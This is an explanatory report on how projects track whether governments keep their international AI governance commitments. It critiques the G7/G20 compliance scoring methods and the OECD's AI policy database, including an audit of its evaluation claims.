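# Tracking whether states carry out their AI governance commitments

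## What states have promised on AI, and what would count as keeping it

Since 2018, governments have made one another many promises about artificial intelligence (AI). They have promised, for example, to develop safety tests for advanced systems, invest in research, protect privacy and meet again the following year. A commitment is a statement in which a government says it will do something, whether or not the statement is legally binding. Most AI commitments are not binding and appear in declarations, principles and summit statements, which international lawyers call soft law.

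Companies, researchers and campaign groups take part in many of the negotiations, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the bargaining and the implementation. No court checks whether states keep their summit pledges, but several projects try to. A tracker is any project that records or scores what governments did about their commitments. Before its staff can score anything, they have to decide exactly what a government promised and what evidence would show that it delivered.

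### The main promises

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum of seven rich democracies in which the European Union (EU) also takes part. Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025) counts 24 AI commitments at the G7's 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, and none at any earlier summit. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which mostly rich countries agree policy standards, adopted its AI Principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD can adopt binding Decisions, but for AI it chose a Recommendation, a political commitment by adherents to do their best to carry it out. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents, 36 OECD members and six partner countries. Saudi Arabia has since joined them.

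In 2023 the spread of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, prompted another round of commitments. The leaders of the G7 (2023) endorsed guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. According to the European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), the code is voluntary. Most of it concerns what companies should do, so tracking states means checking the smaller part that governments took on themselves, chiefly a policy framework and a work plan, both due by the end of that year.

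Two days later, at Bletchley Park, Britain opened the first in a series of international AI summits. Its joint text is the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three documents from the Seoul summit. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with an early list of signatories, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does the same for the latest summit. The signatories changed from summit to summit. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) notes that China signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom rejected the Paris statement, but a year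 later they and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

Only one of the main texts is a treaty, the framework convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature to its members, the EU and the outside states that helped negotiate it. Signing alone creates few duties. The full obligations begin once a signatory has ratified the convention and it has entered into force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026.

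| Text | Date | Who signed | Binding? | One thing promised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 22 May 2019 | 42 governments at the start | No | A report on implementation after five years | OECD |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders | No | A work plan from ministers by the end of 2023 | G7 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | No | Support for an international research network on the safety of the most capable AI | UK Government |
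| Seoul summit texts | 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | No | Work on thresholds for severe risk, aiming at proposals before the Paris summit | Australian Government |
| Council of Europe convention | Open since 5 September 2024 | 20 states and the EU | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force | A report from each party within two years of joining | Council of Europe |
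| Paris statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (early list) | No | A network of observatories on AI and jobs | Prime Minister of Canada |
| New Delhi declaration | 18–19 February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund (early list) | No | A voluntary shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI | Embassy of India in Belgrade |

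Governments kept signing after the ceremonies, so the number of signatories depends on the date of the list, and a tracker has to choose a date before grading them. For New Delhi, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later. For Paris, Kirton lists 62 countries, while the early Canadian copy lists 58.

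### Promises that can be checked, and promises that can hardly be broken

The table lists one of the more concrete commitments in each text. Most of the surrounding text is vaguer, and some commitments are so vague that no government could break them.

The G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, produced one commitment that is easy to check and one that is not. The leaders tasked their ministers with "delivering a workplan on AI and energy, before the end of this year". Anyone can check whether a workplan existed by the end of 2025. The leaders also asked ministers to "explore strategic investments" that would speed up the use of AI in the public sector. A government could satisfy this by holding one meeting on the subject, even if it invested nothing.

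A practical test is to describe in advance the evidence that would show a breach. This is easy when a commitment names a body, a date or a sum of money, but close to impossible when it uses verbs such as "promote", "explore" or "work towards", because almost any activity counts to some degree and inaction by one ministry does not rule out action by another. Trackers still score such promises. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, for example, gave the G7 100% for a 2019 pledge to "continue to explore ways" of advancing its work on AI.

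Drafters can also loosen commitments in other ways. The OECD Recommendation says governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research, so a government that considers it and declines has complied. At Bletchley, governments resolved to act on the risks of the most capable systems "as appropriate". In the New Delhi declaration, they mostly "take note of" schemes that the same sentences describe as voluntary, and it is hard to see what would count as failing to do so.

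The wording from Seoul is trickier because it contains a deadline. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which an AI system's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The deadline therefore applies only to an ambition to have proposals, not to the thresholds themselves. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported the passage as a commitment to develop shared risk thresholds, under a headline about red lines. Anyone tracking compliance from that article would hold the governments to a firmer promise than they made.

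States can change even a firm deadline. The OECD's member states originally told their digital policy committee to report on the implementation of the Recommendation on AI five years after its adoption, and the committee did so in 2024. The member states revised the Recommendation that year, and it now calls for the next report within five years of the revision and later ones at least every ten years.

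A commitment's legal force is separate from how easily it can be checked. The Kananaskis workplan was not binding but was easy to check. The Council of Europe convention will bind its parties, but many of its articles require them only to "adopt or maintain measures" of their choice towards a broad end, such as respect for human dignity. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. But each party also has duties that can be checked, including reporting on time and setting up or designating at least one independent body to oversee compliance.

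A checkable promise is not necessarily worth much. The Bletchley governments said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which was easy to verify but required little of them. A vague sentence may do more good if it gives an official something to cite in a budget dispute, but such influence is very hard to trace. Vague wording probably also attracts more signatories. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and both the United States and China endorsed the non-binding text that came out of it.

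### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

Even when a promise is clear enough to check, asking whether a state kept it can mean several things. Scholars of international law, including Raustiala in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguish compliance, implementation and effectiveness. Compliance is whether a government's conduct matches what the commitment says, whatever the reason. Implementation is the steps a government takes to carry out the commitment, such as passing a law, funding a body or running tests. Effectiveness is whether the commitment changed the problem it was meant to address.

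The EU's position under the Council of Europe convention shows how widely compliance, implementation and effectiveness can differ. Each party must address the risks that arise when private companies develop and use AI, and must declare how it intends to do so. When the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, it declared that it would meet this duty through its own AI Act, which dates from 13 June 2024, nearly three months before the convention opened for signature. If the Act covers what the convention requires, the EU complies on this point without having taken any new step, so there is almost no implementation to record. If the Act made automated hiring fairer, that would be an effect of the Act, and the convention's own effectiveness inside the EU on this point would be roughly nil.

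This is allowed, since the words "adopt or maintain" plainly let a party rely on laws it already has. Because of the word "maintain", a party that later repealed such a law might breach the convention, and the fear of doing so might keep the law in place. To detect that effect, a tracker would need to know what the government would have done without the treaty, and governments seldom leave evidence of that.

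The duty also varies between parties. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures". The convention permits both, so an assessor who held both countries to the same standard would be misreading it.

Political scientists met the same difficulty long before states made commitments on AI. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties, but argued that this is often because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Even perfect compliance with a shallow promise is therefore weak evidence that the promise achieved anything.

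### The stages of implementation

States usually carry out their commitments only in part, so it helps to ask how far each one has progressed. For example, a government might promise at a summit that, from January 2028, a public laboratory will test every advanced AI model before it goes on sale in the country, to see how much it could help someone make biological weapons.

The lowest stage is *restated*, when the minister repeats the promise in a national AI strategy and nothing else has changed. The promise is *assigned to a body* when the cabinet gives the job to the national standards agency, so that somebody has to answer for delays. It is *funded and staffed* once parliament has voted 30 million euros and the agency has hired 40 testers. At this point the testers can see only the models that companies choose to share. The promise gains *legal force* when parliament passes a law requiring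 developers to hand over each model 60 days before release. It reaches the last stage, *used in practice*, when the testers examine a real model, find that it gives dangerous help, and hold up its sale until the developer has fixed it.

Each stage leaves different evidence: a strategy document, a cabinet decision, a budget line and a payroll, a statute, a test report. The early kinds are the easiest to find but show the least about whether a state has kept its promise. A tracker that counts strategies could rate this country highly before anyone there had tested anything.

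Governments often take these steps in a different order. One may pass the law but leave the agency without staff, while another runs a well-funded laboratory for years on voluntary access. A later government can also cut the budget and return the promise to an earlier stage. Reaching a late stage does not guarantee compliance either. The country could have its law, its money and its 40 testers by January 2028 and still break its promise if models are going on sale untested. Even if it kept its promise by testing every model on time, the danger would remain if weapon makers downloaded an untested model from abroad.

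### Why people track the gap

People track whether states keep their AI commitments for different reasons. The plainest is to hold governments to account. Where no court can enforce a promise, bad publicity is close to the only penalty, and journalists, voters and other governments need a record to work from. Officials also want to learn which policies work. An OECD stocktaking, *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, collected examples of national policies under each of the ten principles so that policymakers could borrow from one another, though a list of policies cannot show which are worth borrowing. Others want to forecast whether governments would keep stronger rules on AI if they agreed to them. Treaty scholars disagree on that question. *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* describes a range of views, with those who would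 manage compliance problems without coercion at one end and those who want enforcement wherever states have strong incentives to cheat at the other. Downs and colleagues favour enforcement and argue that a good record on easy promises is weak evidence of how states would treat demanding ones. Some scholars went further and proposed to stop studying compliance at all. Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, calls that an over-correction, because without the measure it is harder to observe how law affects behaviour. For AI, it is probably sensible to keep scoring compliance and to record beside each score how much the promise demanded.

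## The G7 and G20 compliance reports

The best-known scores for summit promises come from the University of Toronto. Its G7 Research Group, a network of students, scholars and professionals, has reported every year since 1996 on whether G7 members kept their summit promises. In 2009 a sister body, the G20 Research Group, and a team of researchers in Moscow began doing the same for the Group of Twenty (G20), a wider forum that includes China, India and Brazil. Politicians quote the results. In 2015 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, cited the university when she put the G7's compliance at about 80% and Germany's at 87%. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) reprints her remarks on its first page. Both groups have scored promises on AI, all at 75% or higher.

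### From communiqué to percentage

To score compliance, analysts first extract the commitments from the texts that leaders publish at the end of a summit. They follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which counts a passage as a commitment if the members jointly state that they will do something in future, the statement is precise enough to measure, and its verb is politically binding. "Commit", "pledge" and "will" qualify, and "promote" and "support" sometimes do, depending on the context. "Welcome" and "look forward to" do not, so the Bletchley governments' sentence about meeting again in 2024 does not count as a commitment.

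The analysts also split single sentences into several commitments. At Charlevoix the leaders promised to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in developing AI, and Kirton, who has long led the G7 group, counts that as three commitments. For Kananaskis, he counts five quantum commitments in a sentence where the leaders only "acknowledge" what the technology will require. The totals are therefore somewhat imprecise. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives 148 commitments for Kananaskis, while the manual the Global Governance Program issued a few weeks earlier gives 150.

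A volunteer network cannot investigate 148 commitments for each of eight members (seven countries and the EU), so the group picks about twenty to score. Its leaders, student executives and partner institutions rank the candidates. They try to cover the summit's main themes and to draw from each document in proportion to the number of commitments it contains. They may also consider whether reliable information will be available and whether members could make measurable progress within a year. Last, they may consider which commitments the host country's ministries regard as significant, so one of the governments being assessed has a small influence on the selection.

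Each selected promise then gets its own coding rule. An earlier edition of the manual, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020), contains the scoring instructions. The director of compliance studies is supposed to draft all the rules so that they are consistent. Each rule defines the words of the promise and sets out which actions earn each of three scores: +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no progress or for action against the promise.

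For the next several months, analysts gather public evidence, usually with one analyst to a country. The Kananaskis scores cover actions from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026. Analysts look first at government press releases, then at material from international organisations and established news outlets, and footnote what they use. A country scores −1 if the analyst has searched everywhere and found nothing. When there is plenty of evidence, the analyst may stop at about eight actions, provided these are enough for full compliance.

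Finally the group averages the members' scores and converts the average into a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) / 2 × 100

At Kananaskis, for example, the leaders committed to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, including access to computing power. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU each scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average across the eight members is +0.75. Adding 1 and halving the result gives 0.875, which rounds to 88%.

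Six of the eight members, or 75%, complied fully with this promise, and half marks for Japan and the United States bring the score to 88%. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen report average compliance of 80% across the twenty Kananaskis promises, a figure that also includes half marks. Their table holds 160 scores, of which 106 are +1, 45 are 0 and nine are −1, so members complied fully in 66% of cases.

### The AI record

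In December 2025 Kirton put the G7's average compliance on AI since 2018 at 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects over the G7's history. He concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits.

The 92% average is based on four commitments. Kirton counted 127 G7 commitments by then, but 22 of them are on quantum technology, which leaves 105 on AI. Most of the 127 date from 2024 and 2025, which the average does not cover. The leaders made 32 AI commitments from 2018 to 2023, so the average covers one in eight of them. Three more scores have followed, from the 2024 Apulia summit and from Kananaskis, lowering the average to about 91%.

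| G7 summit | AI promise scored | AI score | All promises scored at that summit | Source of the AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs and for people at risk of being left out | 75% | – | Kirton |
| Biarritz 2019 | Continue to explore ways to advance work on AI | 100% | – | Kirton |
| Cornwall 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open, human-centric approach to AI | 94% | 90% | Kirton |
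| Hiroshima 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima Process by the end of the year | 100% | 96% | Kirton |
| Apulia 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% | 92% | Rudolph and MacKellar |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% | 80% | van Nieuwstadt and Goheen |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% | 80% | van Nieuwstadt and Goheen |

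The AI record looks less special next to the summit averages in the fourth column, which come from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen. Recent summits have scored well above 78% on almost everything. At Cornwall, Hiroshima and Apulia, the AI promise beat the summit average by two to four points. That lead means very little, because with eight members, changing one country's rating by one step changes a promise's score by about six points. The Kananaskis lead is larger, at eight points, but it is based on only two promises.

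The seven promises also differed greatly in what they required. The Hiroshima promise specified a body and a deadline, which the ministers met. But the members set up the process jointly, so full marks for every member largely reflect a single event. The Biarritz promise, by contrast, contained almost nothing that analysts could fail a member on.

For the Apulia promise, Rudolph and MacKellar publish a stricter coding rule. A member needed at least four strong actions to score +1, such as funding research into how AI will change jobs or setting up retraining schemes. Attending meetings and voicing support counted as weak actions, which could earn at most 0. A member that promoted AI at work but did nothing for inclusion would have scored −1. France scored 0, and every other member scored +1. Even this rule measures only what governments did, not whether AI made any workplace fairer.

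None of the seven promises concerned safety research or privacy, although the leaders had made commitments on both at Charlevoix. The gap is clearest at Kananaskis. Kirton marks eight of the 47 commitments in that summit's AI statement as recognising risks, and none of the eight is among the twenty that the group scored. Besides the promises on small firms and energy, the group scored one other commitment from the statement, on closing "digital divides" with developing countries, and compliance was 94%. The AI scores from Kananaskis therefore measure how far governments helped to spread AI, but not how far they controlled its risks. Scoring one of the eight might not have helped much, since most only attach a condition to adoption, such as respect for personal data.

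The AI statement supplied 32% of the summit's commitments, so under the group's own selection rule about six of the twenty scored commitments should have come from it, but only three did. The quantum statement also had three scored, with less than half as many commitments. The group also did not score the commitment to produce a workplan on AI and energy, which was easy to check. According to Kirton, the G7's energy ministers delivered the workplan at their meeting in Toronto on 30–31 October, two months before the deadline. Scoring that commitment would have raised the AI average, so the group does not seem to have made its selection to flatter governments. Still, readers cannot treat the scored commitments as a fair sample of what the G7 said about AI.

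### How the G20 scored 100% on AI

The G20's leaders met in New Delhi in September 2023 and promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all twenty members a perfect score of +1, so China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States scored the same as the EU.

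The coding rule splits the commitment into two parts, promoting international cooperation on AI and furthering discussion of its international governance. A member that did both got +1, one that only promoted cooperation got 0, and one that did neither got −1. The definitions make both parts easy to satisfy. "Promote" covers support for existing efforts as well as new ones, and "further" means the same as "promote". Verbal affirmation can count as an action. Because work on international governance is itself cooperative, evidence for the second part also counts toward the first.

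Argentina's entry shows what can count under such a rule. Two months before the final report, *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave the country only 0, based on three items. In September 2023 Argentina helped to organise a seminar on web accessibility and AI, where a panel discussed what AI could do for people with disabilities and the need to agree on regulation. The next month it held a regional conference that looked at guidelines for regulating AI in South America. In March 2024 it joined the consensus when the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development. The analyst called the resolution strong action on cooperation but found no strong action on governance.

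Another analyst might well have decided differently, because a regional conference about regional AI rules looks much like a discussion of international governance, and the coding rule requires only some action, however weak.

In the final report the analyst added six items and raised the score to +1. Four are a second UN resolution, two declarations by G20 ministers and a regional summit of parliamentarians in Buenos Aires. The other two are Argentina's entry into a group of countries that support the Hiroshima Process and its part in adopting the text of the Council of Europe convention. Both date from May 2024, before the interim period closed on the 19th, so Argentina's score rose partly because the analyst knew more about what it had already done. The analyst also credits Argentina with "signing" the convention, but the evidence listed is the adoption of the text, nearly four months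 before the convention opened for signature.

Argentina and Mexico were the only members to score 0 in the interim report. The other eighteen scored +1, so the average was +0.90, or 95%. The average rose to 100% once Argentina and Mexico also scored +1.

The General Assembly adopted the UN resolution without a vote, so each of the G20's nineteen countries could claim some credit for it. If joining that consensus was enough to count as cooperation, none of the nineteen could score below 0, and their average would be at least 50% even if none of them did anything on its own initiative.

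Much of the other evidence consists of further promises. For Australia, Raina and Batra list the Bletchley Declaration and the three Seoul texts. For Argentina, they list a declaration in which G20 ministers reaffirmed their commitment to promote AI's benefits and govern its risks. These are mostly restatements, the lowest stage of implementation, but here they count towards the full score of +1. Brazil's entry includes a speech in which President Lula called for experts from developing countries to join a scientific panel on AI. Some items have more substance, such as Australia's talks with the EU about how the AI Act was working, but no country needed them to score +1.

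The 100% score is probably an accurate measure of compliance, because the leaders promised to keep talking and did. But a score that every member gets cannot help anyone compare members or decide which ones to press. In the same declaration, the leaders also promised to pursue an approach to regulation that weighs AI's benefits against its risks. That wording is loose too, but scoring that promise would at least have required the analysts to look at domestic rules.

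### Vague verbs and credit for old work

Kirton has tried to adjust the compliance scores for weakly worded promises. In a March 2026 addition to the Global Governance Program's manual, he sorts promises by their verbs. He treats "adopt", "implement" and "promote" as ambitious because they signal that a government will do more than before. He halves the score of any promise that uses "continue", "sustain" or "develop a roadmap", which signal no such increase. At the interim stage, the twelve ambitious promises from Kananaskis averaged 78%, and the eight unambitious ones averaged 35% after halving. The weighted average is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 35, or 61%, compared with 75% without the adjustment.

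Kirton then treats the 35% as a finding and remarks on the paradox that governments comply far more with ambitious promises than with unambitious ones. Most of that gap comes from the halving. Without it, the unambitious promises average about 70%, the figure that reproduces the overall 75%, and the gap is about eight points.

Even a difference of eight points is interesting, because one might expect easy promises to score higher. The Global Governance Program reported in 2020 that Kirton and Jessica Rapson had also found a link between strong wording and compliance in earlier work. They coded the verbs in more than 200 G20 commitments, and strong verbs predicted compliance better than any other factor they examined. Strong wording may push governments to act, or governments may save it for things they already mean to do.

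But a promise's verb is a poor guide to how much the promise demands. "Promote" counts as ambitious, although under the 2020 definitions analysts can accept old efforts as promotion, so the New Delhi promise would keep its 100%. Anyone can check whether a roadmap exists, yet "develop a roadmap" counts as unambitious. The G7's promise of a roadmap for trade in critical minerals scored 31%, the lowest of the twenty promises scored from Kananaskis.

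The groups also give credit for work that began before the promise. A member that had already done everything a commitment requires gets +1 as long as it does not backslide. It would be odd to fail a country for ratifying a treaty early, but this rule means a member can score +1 without doing anything new. The problem is greater with open-ended promises. On its face, the Kananaskis promise to "sustain" investment in AI for small firms only requires a government with an existing programme to keep funding it.

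The Global Governance Program has loosened its instructions to analysts on governments that fulfill a promise by chance. In 2020 it told them not to count this as compliance, but in 2026 it told them they could, because they need not show strict causality. The change fits the usual meaning of compliance, but the same paragraph of the 2026 instructions still requires "conscious new or altered effort". Analysts who follow different parts of that paragraph will give different scores.

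For comparison, the Global Governance Program's 2020 manual cites researchers at Laval University in Quebec, who found that four Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 had fulfilled on average 33% of their campaign pledges after one year and 72% by the end of their terms. G7 members average 78% compliance with their summit commitments within about a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because parties write their pledges for a term of roughly four years and the scoring methods differ. Still, it seems likely that summit promises are easier to keep, or that the Toronto analysts score more generously.

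### Half marks and fresh starts

A score of 0 becomes 50% on the public scale, and analysts give it for very different reasons. Under the Global Governance Program's instructions, they give it both to a government that has launched something but not finished it by the next summit and to one whose constitution prevents it from acting. A country halfway through passing a difficult AI law would look the same in the table as one that cannot legislate on the matter or one that had made a token effort. Publishing the number of members at each score beside the percentage would reduce the confusion, but it would not show why a member received a 0.

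The yearly cycle causes a different problem, because the group starts again after each summit with a new set of promises and counts a repeated promise as a new one. For targets several years away, analysts judge whether a member is on pace. This works for a sum of money or a percentage cut, but few AI promises contain either. Suppose a government opened a fund in April 2026 to help small firms adopt AI, earned +1 in June and closed the fund in September. The Kananaskis score would not change, and a later report would record the closure only if the G7 made a similar promise again and the group chose to score it. The cycle can also give slow work too little credit. A law that takes three years to pass earns half marks in the first year and may earn nothing when it passes.

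### The groups' case, and a missing test

Almost all the evidence for these criticisms comes from the groups' own publications. The groups print the coding rule, sources and reasoning for each country, often with the analyst's name, which is why an outsider can dispute Argentina's score. They invite corrections and say they will change a score if new material warrants it. The Global Governance Program also concedes that the scored promises are not a random sample, that some take longer than a year to carry out, and that a summit cannot take full credit for what governments did afterwards.

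The groups also argue that somebody outside government has to do this work. The G20's own Development Working Group has issued annual updates on development commitments since 2013, according to T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency. But the G20 Research Group points out that governments dislike singling out a member or giving themselves unacceptably low marks. The Toronto analysts do give low marks. For the Kananaskis summit, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave the United States −1 on three promises, and the country's average fell between the interim and final reports.

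The third argument is the length of the record. The G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Summit Compliance Data Sets by Issue, 1985-2013* (2015) cover 425 commitments, and *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* uses 5,407 member scores from summits between 2008 and 2018 to study what makes compliance more likely. No other record of summit promises on AI has as much history for comparison. Comparisons need care, however, because each promise has its own coding rule. Argentina scored +1 on the New Delhi promise with conferences, declarations and UN resolutions, while a +1 on the Apulia promise required at least four strong actions.

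Neither group appears to have published a measure of coder agreement, meaning how often two people who apply the same rule independently give the same score. The Global Governance Program describes a procedure in which an analyst writes a country's report and submits it to a team leader. This can catch mistakes, but it does not show whether a second analyst would have given the same score without seeing the first.

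Some disagreement is likely because analysts have to judge the combined effect of many actions, and the instructions sometimes conflict. In one chapter of the 2020 manual, a lack of evidence means a score of −1, but under the report template at the back, analysts leave countries without data out of the average. The choice could matter most for governments that publish little in English. Volunteers write the reports without direct funding, and small errors get through. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give the promise on border management 94% in their summary and 100% in their table, and Australia's entry in the New Delhi report attributes the Council of Europe's convention to the EU.

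The groups could test the coding rule with fairly little work, since they have already published the evidence. They could take fifty country entries, remove the scores and concluding paragraphs, and ask a second set of analysts to score them from the rule alone. The test should include many entries that the original analysts scored 0, because on promises like New Delhi's, where nearly every country gets +1, the two sets of analysts would mostly agree even if the rule were poor.

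## The OECD's policy database and implementation index

The OECD mostly asks governments to supply evidence, while the Toronto analysts search for it themselves, on about twenty promises a year. In February 2020 the OECD opened OECD.AI, a website with a public database of AI policies, and six years later it added an index that turns data about its members into country scores. (It also collects reports from AI companies under the Hiroshima Process.) The OECD built the database to help officials learn from one another, not to grade them, but researchers also use it as a record of what governments have done about AI.

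### How a policy becomes an entry

Each participating government has a national contact point, who tells the OECD about its AI policies. In the database's early years, OECD staff took most of the material from their surveys of the contact points. Today contact points and OECD analysts both submit entries.

The database's entry about itself, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), shows what the form records: the policy's name, category and type, whether it is active, the year it began, whether it is binding, any relevant links, and who added and last changed the entry. A contact point added this entry on 9 July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it on 25 December. The overview, which would normally describe the policy, still reads "To be determined".

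STIP Compass, a related database that the OECD runs with the European Commission, covers science and innovation policy. Its respondents also choose target groups from a fixed list. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere et al., 2026) gives the example of a Canadian directive on automated decisions by federal agencies. Its codes classify it as a standard and as regulation or soft law, aimed at national government, civil society and firms of any size, so people looking for rules that affect firms can find it. The directive also requires an impact assessment before an agency puts a system into service, but none of the codes records whether any agency has carried one out.

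The OECD.AI database held 814 entries from 62 governments in August 2022, according to *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* (Aaronson, 2022). *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) gives a lower figure, nearly 700, perhaps because its count was older or because the OECD had deleted some entries. In July 2025 the OECD replaced the database with the Policy Navigator, which covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. That is about 60% more entries than in 2022, but the OECD also added jurisdictions and sources, so the increase does not show how much government activity on AI grew.

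The OECD also plans a simpler form through which contact points can submit policies directly, with new entries visible in real time. This should make the Navigator more current, but it will also show readers more unchecked material unless analysts check each entry before it appears. A separate planning tool, the AI Policy Toolkit, helps governments map their existing policies, set priorities and find examples from elsewhere, but it is not a tracker.

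### What an entry proves

An entry is good evidence that someone told the OECD about a policy. If its link works, the entry usually also shows that a document or public body exists. That is enough to check whether a state kept a promise to publish a strategy, but not whether it kept a promise to test AI models or retrain workers.

The field for binding and non-binding policies helps a little by separating laws from guidance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) goes further by coding the duties in each instrument, but it too leaves out what happens in practice.

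A missing entry is even weaker evidence, because contact points do not list everything their governments do. Aaronson found that only Argentina and Egypt had listed their part in UNESCO's work on an agreement about ethical AI, although many other countries took part. Only Chile had listed trade agreements with provisions on AI. Applying the Toronto groups' rule for missing evidence to the OECD's database alone would have marked nearly every government as failing to cooperate at UNESCO.

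The number of entries is a poor guide to how active a government is, because it also depends on how much the government's contact point reports. Some contact points report everything their government does, while others report much less. The EU led in 2022 with 58 entries, followed by the United States with 55 and the United Kingdom with 50. Turkey had 32, as many as Germany, and Colombia had 29, as many as France. Ten governments supplied nearly half of all usable entries.

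### Aaronson's audit

Susan Aaronson, a researcher at George Washington University, and her assistant Emily Tyler reviewed the whole database in the summer of 2022. They compared entries with governments' own websites, sorted the entries by type and looked for evaluations, meaning studies of whether a programme had achieved its objectives. Thirty of the 814 entries were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780.

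| Type of policy | Entries | Entries that governments described as evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 174 | 13 |
| Funded programmes | 134 | 19 |
| New government bodies | 82 | 2 |
| Platforms and infrastructure | 79 | 3 |
| Principles and guidance | 73 | 4 |
| Regulations and legislation | 56 | 4 |
| All other types | 182 | 3 |
| Total | 780 | 48 |

Strategies outnumbered regulations and laws by about three to one. Aaronson's types do not match the stages of implementation exactly, and she acknowledges that many entries fit more than one type. Still, the largest group is planning documents, which are evidence of only the earliest stages.

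Aaronson then checked the 48 entries that governments had described as evaluated. According to the *Executive Summary* of the published version, she found four evaluations and three other studies with no stated method, which she treated as still in progress. Of the remaining 41 entries, 27 had no link to an evaluation and eight led to reports that described a programme without assessing it. Three links led to error pages, two led to government sites that did not contain the evaluation, and one led to a Japanese document that she could not translate.

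Aaronson's leading figure is four evaluations for 814 initiatives, or 0.49%. It probably makes governments look worse than they were. She counted the evaluations she could reach from the OECD's website, and governments may have carried out others without reporting them. The 814 also include the blank entries and many things that nobody would normally evaluate, such as 31 government reports. But the rate is low even in a fairer comparison. If all four evaluations had covered funded programmes, they would still amount to only 3% of the 134 such programmes.

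The result for the 48 entries where a government reported an evaluation matters more for tracking, because Aaronson could confirm only four of those evaluations, or 8%. Anyone tracking policies who relied on the governments' descriptions would have counted twelve times as many evaluations as she found.

The OECD commented on an early draft that governments had launched most of the initiatives in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too soon to evaluate them. Its staff added that they encourage governments to evaluate their programmes and to plan what data they will need. Aaronson replied that some of the programmes had started decades earlier. The OECD's point is fair for a three-year-old research programme, and it could explain why so few governments claimed an evaluation at all, but not why governments described 48 initiatives as evaluated when most of the evaluations could not be found. It also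 gets weaker with time, since a programme that began in 2019 is now seven years old.

Another problem is that some of the listed programmes began long before the OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Italy's entry for the Cineca supercomputing centre gave a starting date of 1969, although according to a footnote in the published version of *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, the research consortium behind the centre dates from that year but the centre itself probably does not. Belgium listed a microelectronics institute that began its research in 1984, and Australia listed a scheme from 1991 that supports joint work between researchers and industry. Such entries cannot show that a government did anything new because of the OECD's Recommendation, though the programmes may well do useful work on AI today. Anyone using the entries to measure implementation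 would have to remove programmes that began before May 2019 and had not changed since.

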